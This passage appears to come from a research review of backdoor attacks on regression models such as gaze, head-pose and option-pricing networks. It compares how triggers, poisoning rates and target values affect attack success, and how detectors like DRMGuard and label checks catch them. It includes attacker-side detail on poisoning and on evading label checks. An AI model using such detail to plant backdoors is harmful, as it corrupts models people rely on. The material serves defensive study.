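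| Bentsnijder, gaze | About 100° from normal predictions | 5% | Under 1° in 6 of 12 trigger settings, about 100° in 3 | Not given for each setting |
| Gulyás, head pose | Straight forward | 5% to 50% | Close to 0° (calculated) | 99.95% to 100% (10° in each angle) |
| Surdykowski, gaze, wave trigger | Straight ahead | 10% | 0.05° to 0.90° | 100% (5°) |
| Surdykowski, gaze, random trigger | Straight ahead | Presumably 10% | 1.27° to 8.87° | 24% to 99% (5°) |
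| van de Meene, gaze | About 11° from normal predictions | Adjustable | 0.78° | 99.2% (5°) |

**A backdoor can work even when its target value never appears in the clean data.** With a wave pattern as the trigger, Vidican's model missed the upward target by only 0.44°, compared with an average error of 1.74° on clean images. Coster's model was also more accurate on triggered images than on clean ones. This makes sense because the model only has to output a constant when the trigger is present, but otherwise has to estimate the angle from the face.

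The trigger mattered much more than the target. In Bentsnijder's tests, the model's output missed the target by an average of 98° when the trigger was a yellow square covering 1% of the image, and by 0.70° when the square covered 2%. *Backdoor Attack on gaze estimation* (Reda, 2023) compared 31 triggers at a poisoning rate of 10%. The misses ranged from 0.02° for a set of horizontal lines to 12.4° for a small square in the top right corner.

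Bentsnijder's results look mostly all-or-nothing, as we would expect from training on absolute error. The trigger hit its target almost exactly in half of the settings and failed completely in a quarter. The other three settings had average misses of 3.48°, 6.05° and 13.75°. These averages could hide the same pattern, since a trigger that worked perfectly on 86% of images and did nothing on the other 14% would give an average miss of about 14°.

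The closest comparison between an absent target and a more ordinary one comes from Vidican and Surdykowski, who each attacked the same type of network on the same gaze dataset, with wave patterns of the same strength. The predictions missed the upward target by 0.44° and the straight-ahead target by 0.18°. We would expect a larger miss for the upward target because of the pull towards ordinary values, but Surdykowski used twice as much poison and a different wave. Small changes to the wave also moved Surdykowski's results between 0.05° and 0.90°, so the difference could easily be unrelated to the target.

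A rare target may matter more when there is little poison. With Coster's checkerboard trigger, predictions missed the target by 0.50° at 1% poison (about 1,060 images), 2.0° at 0.5% and 8.6° at 0.3%. When the checkerboard was placed at random in each image, the miss at 0.5% rose to 18°. But results at the lowest rates are erratic, and the randomly placed checkerboard missed by 87° at 0.3% and only 37° at 0.1%. The theses with forward-facing targets used at least 5% poison in their main dirty-label attacks, so those results can't be compared with these.

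### Does a frontal pose succeed because it is common?

Coster suspects that the rarity of the sideways pose helped the attack, and that a more frequent target, such as a head facing forward, might have caused more errors. This would fit the classification argument about poison share. In Gulyás's version of the same dataset, 27.26% of images lie within the target range, so with 10% poison only about 29% of the labels in that range would be poisoned. If the clean data had no labels near the target value, all the labels there would be poisoned.

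Gulyás's results don't support this suspicion, at least when much of the training set is poisoned. The backdoor with the forward-facing target succeeded on nearly every triggered image, and its predictions seem to have been almost exact. With half of the training set poisoned, the average error was 6.30° on clean validation images and half as much, 3.15°, on the validation set containing triggers. If half of the images in the set containing triggers had the trigger, as the figures at other poisoning rates also suggest, those images contributed almost no error.

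The frequency of the pose doesn't explain this success either. Gulyás also counted how many images from outside the target range moved into it when the trigger appeared. With 10% poison, 91.4% of them did. Since the model placed all triggered images in the range, it must have already mistaken the other 8.6% for forward-facing heads without the trigger.

van de Meene measured the base rate directly. A clean model landed within 5° of the target on 11.7% of triggered images, compared with 99.2% for the backdoored model. The backdoor therefore accounts for 87.5 percentage points of the success rate, or 99% of the room left above the base rate.

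A gaze straight ahead is also uncommon in the training data. Vidican found 1,068 images with both gaze angles within 0.05 radians (2.9°) of zero, out of about 36,000 training images. If labels are about as dense slightly further from zero, roughly 7% of the images would lie within Surdykowski's 5° tolerance. That share is far too small to explain success rates close to 100%, though it could account for part of the faintest random trigger's 24% success rate.

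Clean-label attacks are different, because a common target clearly helps them. In one of Gulyás's tests, the attacker put the trigger on every forward-facing training image without changing the labels. A much weaker version of the trigger at test time had a success rate of 28.38%. That is slightly above the 27.26% of images in the dataset that face forward anyway, and the trigger moved only 3.94% of the other images into the target range. The full-strength trigger had a success rate of 53.95% and moved 31.77% of the other images into the range.

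A common target also gives a clean-label attacker more images to poison. In classification, class size limits the number of images in the same way, but in regression the attacker can choose how close an image's label must be to the target. Vidican had 1,068 usable images within 0.05 radians of straight ahead, 641 within 0.04 and 363 within 0.03. With the true labels unchanged, the trained models missed the target by 10° to 14°. The attack would have been impossible for an upward gaze because there were no images to poison.

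Regression also allows an attack that falls between clean-label and dirty-label. Vidican relabeled images that were already close to straight ahead as exactly zero, changing each angle by less than 3°. This cut the average miss from 12.88° to 5.21° for one trigger, and from 10.22° to 2.56° for a stronger one. The miss still depended on the number of nearby images. At a fixed trigger strength, it was 5.97° with 641 images and 11.94° with 363.

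Gulyás similarly poisoned half of the heads within 15° of straight forward, setting their labels to zero. The three stronger triggers succeeded at least 99.87% of the time, far more often than the clean-label attack. This comparison is less controlled than Vidican's because the trigger and the target range also changed. Still, both theses suggest that small label changes can make a backdoor much stronger if there are enough clean examples with labels near the target. An attacker who chose a rare target value would have too few of these examples to use this method.

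None of these experiments separates the effect of a target's low density from that of its distance from the average. Removing most of the head-pose images with a yaw, or sideways turn, between 20° and 30° would make a target of 25° rare without moving it further from the average. The tester could plant the same backdoor with and without those images, using the same trigger and poisoned photographs, and compare the misses. To isolate distance, the tester could choose two targets with the same density at different distances from the average. Both tests should include poisoning rates below 1%, where Coster's triggers began to fail.

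## Can defenders detect an unusual target value in regression?

Nobody seems to have tested whether an unusual target value makes a regression backdoor easier to detect. It plausibly does when the defender can see the training labels, because a cluster of poisoned labels stands out most where there are few clean ones. If the defender has only the trained model, an unusual target might be harder to find.

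### No list of targets

Neural Cleanse and MM-BD work through a list of classes, but a gaze model has no such list because it can output any direction. A defender could divide the outputs into cells and treat each cell as a class, but there would be far too many. For head pose, splitting each of the three angles into 5° steps over a range of 100° gives 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 cells.

The cells would also be hard to compare. A trigger that moves predictions into one cell moves them close to the neighbouring cells too. Cells near the average output are probably easy to reach even in a clean model, since hiding the informative part of an image should push its prediction toward the average.

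Du, Liu and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Defending Deep Regression Models Against Backdoor Attacks* that detectors that look for a handful of compromised neurons work poorly on regression models. A classifier picks the label with the highest score, so a few neurons can determine the result by raising the target's score above the rest, but a regression model's output is usually a weighted sum over all the neurons in its last hidden layer.

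### Searching for a constant output

A defender doesn't need to know the target value to use DRMGuard, a detector for regression models. A backdoored model gives nearly the same output for every triggered image, so DRMGuard searches for a small change to the images that makes the model's outputs nearly constant. *SecureGaze* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies much the same method to gaze models only. The defender needs the model and some clean images, which made up 10% of the dataset in DRMGuard's main 2024 tests.

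The search works as follows:

1. The defender trains a second network, the generator, to alter clean images.
2. The training adjusts the generator to minimise λ₁V + λ₂R + D. Here V is the variance of the model's outputs on the altered images, R is a ratio explained below, D is the average change to the pixels, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights.
3. Throughout the search, the defender limits changes to the pixels that affect the model's output most.
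4. If the final D is below a threshold, the defender reports a backdoor.

R is calculated from the model's last layer, where each output, such as the sideways angle of the gaze, depends on the length of the image's feature vector and the angle between that vector and the output's weights. Du and colleagues found that the angle between the feature vector and the weights hardly varies between triggered images. Across four attacks and two datasets, its variance was between 0.02% and 8% of the variance on clean images. R is the angle's variance on the altered images divided by its variance on clean images, so a low R means that the altered images affect the model as triggered images do.

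In the 2024 version, the threshold for D is 3% of the total pixel value of the brightest clean image. SecureGaze instead measures D on a set of clean models and sets the threshold two standard deviations below their average. If D follows a bell curve, about 2% of clean models should fall below this threshold.

Step 3 is needed because a gaze model depends heavily on the eyes. Without it, the generator damaged the eye region, which made the outputs similar, and DRMGuard flagged all ten clean models. Leaving out R had the same result.

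A model that can't see the eyes probably predicts an ordinary gaze direction. False alarms of this kind should therefore point to common values, and an alarm that points to an unusual value would be more credible. DRMGuard already computes the estimate of the target needed for this check, which is the average output on the altered images. This estimate was close to the true target for all four attacks. But DRMGuard's decision depends only on D, not on where the target lies.

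### How well it works, and on which targets

Du and colleagues compared DRMGuard with two detectors designed for classifiers, Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE, which looks for compromised neurons. They adapted both so that the search also adjusts the target value. The table shows the AUC on gaze models. Here, AUC is the chance that a random backdoored model needs a smaller change to its images than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

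| Attack | Neural Cleanse, adapted | FeatureRE, adapted | DRMGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red corner patch | 0.270 | 0.730 | 1.000 |
| Input-aware | 0.300 | 0.560 | 1.000 |
| WaNet | 0.940 | 0.560 | 1.000 |
| Small label changes | 0.005 | 0.545 | 1.000 |
| All four attacks | 0.379 | 0.599 | 1.000 |

Neural Cleanse often did worse than guessing because it tended to find smaller patches for clean models than for backdoored ones. One possible reason is that a search that can adjust the target may settle on an ordinary value that a clean model reaches easily.

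With its fixed threshold, DRMGuard flagged all ten backdoored models for each attack and one of the ten clean ones. It was less reliable on some other datasets. Against WaNet, it flagged eight of ten backdoored models on a second gaze dataset, but also four of the ten clean ones. It flagged all ten backdoored models on one head-pose dataset and seven of ten on another, with no false alarms on either.

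None of these tests compares one target with another. The only target that either paper states is straight ahead, in a SecureGaze demonstration where four volunteers wore a piece of white tape as the trigger. That demonstration tested only the attack. In another test, each model had two triggers with different targets, which Du and colleagues don't specify. DRMGuard again found all ten backdoored models, with one false alarm.

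The reported errors limit how unusual the target in the main gaze tests can have been. On triggered images, the backdoored models' outputs were on average 14° to 16° from the person's true gaze and 0.7° to 3.3° from the target. Adding the two errors for each attack puts the target at most about 18° from the true gaze on average. In Vidican's thesis, which used the same dataset, the upward target was at least 23° from every true gaze. The attack with small label changes also needs clean images with labels near the target, so if all four attacks had the same target, it can't have been a value missing from the data. DRMGuard therefore achieved its good results on that dataset with a fairly ordinary target.

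The target's distance could affect the search even though the objective doesn't include it. Suppose the generator has found part of the trigger, which moves each prediction a share w of the way to the target t. If w varies between images independently of their normal predictions, the variance of the outputs is

E[(1 − w)²] × v + Var(w) × (t − m)²,

where m and v are the mean and variance of the normal predictions, and E is an average over images. Take a single angle with a standard deviation of 10°, so that v = 100, and a partial trigger that works fully on half of the images and not at all on the rest. With a target at the mean, the variance falls from 100 to 50, which encourages the search to continue. With a target 30° away, it rises to 275, which could turn the search away from the trigger before it is complete.

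If the partial trigger moves every prediction by the same share, the second term is zero and distance makes no difference. We don't know which case is closer to real models. We could find out fairly quickly by running DRMGuard on gaze models with the same trigger but different targets, because each search takes about 16 minutes.

### Large errors close to training data

In *Backdoor Attack and Defense for Deep Regression*, Li, Kesidis and colleagues (2021) studied a much simpler model. It estimates the price of a financial option from five numbers, including the option's time to maturity and the volatility of the underlying asset. The model learns from a slow pricing program that gives the correct answer for any input.

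The trigger is a small region of inputs instead of an added pattern. The attacker started with 200,000 correctly priced samples and added 2,000 from that region at 1.5 times the correct price. The attacker then surrounded the region with 8,000 correctly priced samples to stop the false prices from affecting nearby inputs. The model gave between 1.4 and 1.6 times the correct price for 96.5% of new inputs in the region.

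Li and colleagues describe the surrounding samples as necessary, but their results are mixed. Without these samples, the attack still succeeded 97.0% of the time, though the mean squared error on clean inputs rose from 0.031 to 0.040. In a second region, adding 8,000 correct samples lowered the success rate from 95.2% to 84.9% and increased the error on clean inputs.

To find the backdoor, the defender starts from the training samples with the largest errors and adjusts the inputs of each step by step, increasing the squared difference between the model's output and the pricing program's until that difference reaches a local maximum. The defender then counts the training samples close to each maximum. A large error is suspicious if many training samples are nearby, because the model should have learned the right answer there. Large errors far from any training data are not suspicious, since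 models often extrapolate badly.

In the test, this search found 15,847 maxima. Six of them, all in or next to the backdoor region, had more than 1,000 training samples nearby, while no other had more than 500. The samples around those six included 1,823 of the 2,000 mispriced ones and only 24 from the original data. Removing these samples and retraining weakened the backdoor but did not eliminate it, cutting the average error in the backdoor region from 4.17 to 2.54.

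This defence depends on how far the model's output is from the correct one, not on whether the target value is rare, since a false price can be an ordinary price for some other option. An unusual target tends to be further from the correct output, so it should produce larger errors and higher peaks.

An unusual target value only helps the defender if the triggered inputs lie close to plenty of training data. Rare values often come with rare inputs, such as portraits of very old people, where a large error could be mistaken for poor extrapolation. In the option test, the backdoor was detectable because the data around it was dense, and nearly all of that density came from the attacker's own samples. A smaller attack in the same sparse region might have escaped detection.

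The defence also needs a program that gives the correct output for any input. Li and colleagues note that a defender with such a program and the training set could simply recheck every label. No such program exists for gaze, where the correct answer has to be measured.

### Checking the labels

The simplest check is to look for repeated labels. An attack with one fixed target gives every poisoned image exactly the same label, whereas gaze angles measured to several decimal places should seldom repeat. Many identical labels are therefore suspicious, whether the target is common or rare.

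An attacker can avoid this by spreading the labels slightly around the target. The defender then has to look for a surplus in a range of values, which is harder to detect where clean labels are dense. Vidican's data has 1,068 images labelled within 0.05 radians of straight ahead and none labelled as looking upwards. The Poisson calculation used earlier for classes gives a standard deviation of about 33 for the straight-ahead range. The table shows how far different numbers of poisoned images would raise the count for each direction.

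| Poisoned images | Surplus if the target is straight ahead | Surplus if the target is upwards |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.5 standard deviations | 50 labels where there were none |
| 360 (1% of the training set) | 11 standard deviations | 360 labels where there were none |
| 1,800 (5%) | 55 standard deviations | 1,800 labels where there were none |

With 50 poisoned images, the rare target is much easier to spot than the common one, but an attack that small may not work. Vidican's model, trained with 50 poisoned images, missed the upward target by 35° on average. At 1% or 5% poison, both targets would stand out to a defender who knew the normal density of labels. In practice the defender would have to estimate that density, and a peak at straight ahead could easily be innocent, because people often look at the camera. Labels in an otherwise empty range can also have innocent causes, such as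 measurement errors or a new participant who looks up more often.

Vidican chose the upward labels to introduce "a clear and detectable anomaly". The less visible attacks described earlier used only images in which the subject was already looking almost straight ahead, and either kept the original labels or set them to exactly zero.

Keeping the labels hides the attack from any check on labels, but the backdoor barely worked, missing its target by at least 10° on average. Setting the labels to zero worked better, though one trigger still missed by 15.2° and strengthening the best trigger did not help. Vidican concludes that an effective attack of this kind needs a larger dataset. Only about 3% of the training images were close enough to straight ahead, while the original image-classification attack reportedly needed at least 20%.

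Setting the labels to zero can also be detected. Every image whose label was within 0.05 radians of straight ahead now has exactly the same label, which leaves a spike of 1,068 identical values with an empty gap around it. The spike and gap would be visible in a fine histogram but not in a coarse one, because the number of labels in that range doesn't change.

Small label changes may also work without more data. On the same dataset, Du and colleagues' version missed its target by only 0.72°. They used a visible red patch and distorted half of the poisoned images to make their natural features less useful. They don't say how close to the target an image's label had to be for the image to be poisoned, so they may also have poisoned more images than Vidican did.

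When the target value is rare, too few images have true labels near it for an attacker to rely on small label changes. The attacker must give images labels far from their true values, in a range where clean labels are scarce. This is the best reason to expect rare target values to be easier to detect in training data, but it remains an expectation because Vidican didn't run a detector on either kind of attack.
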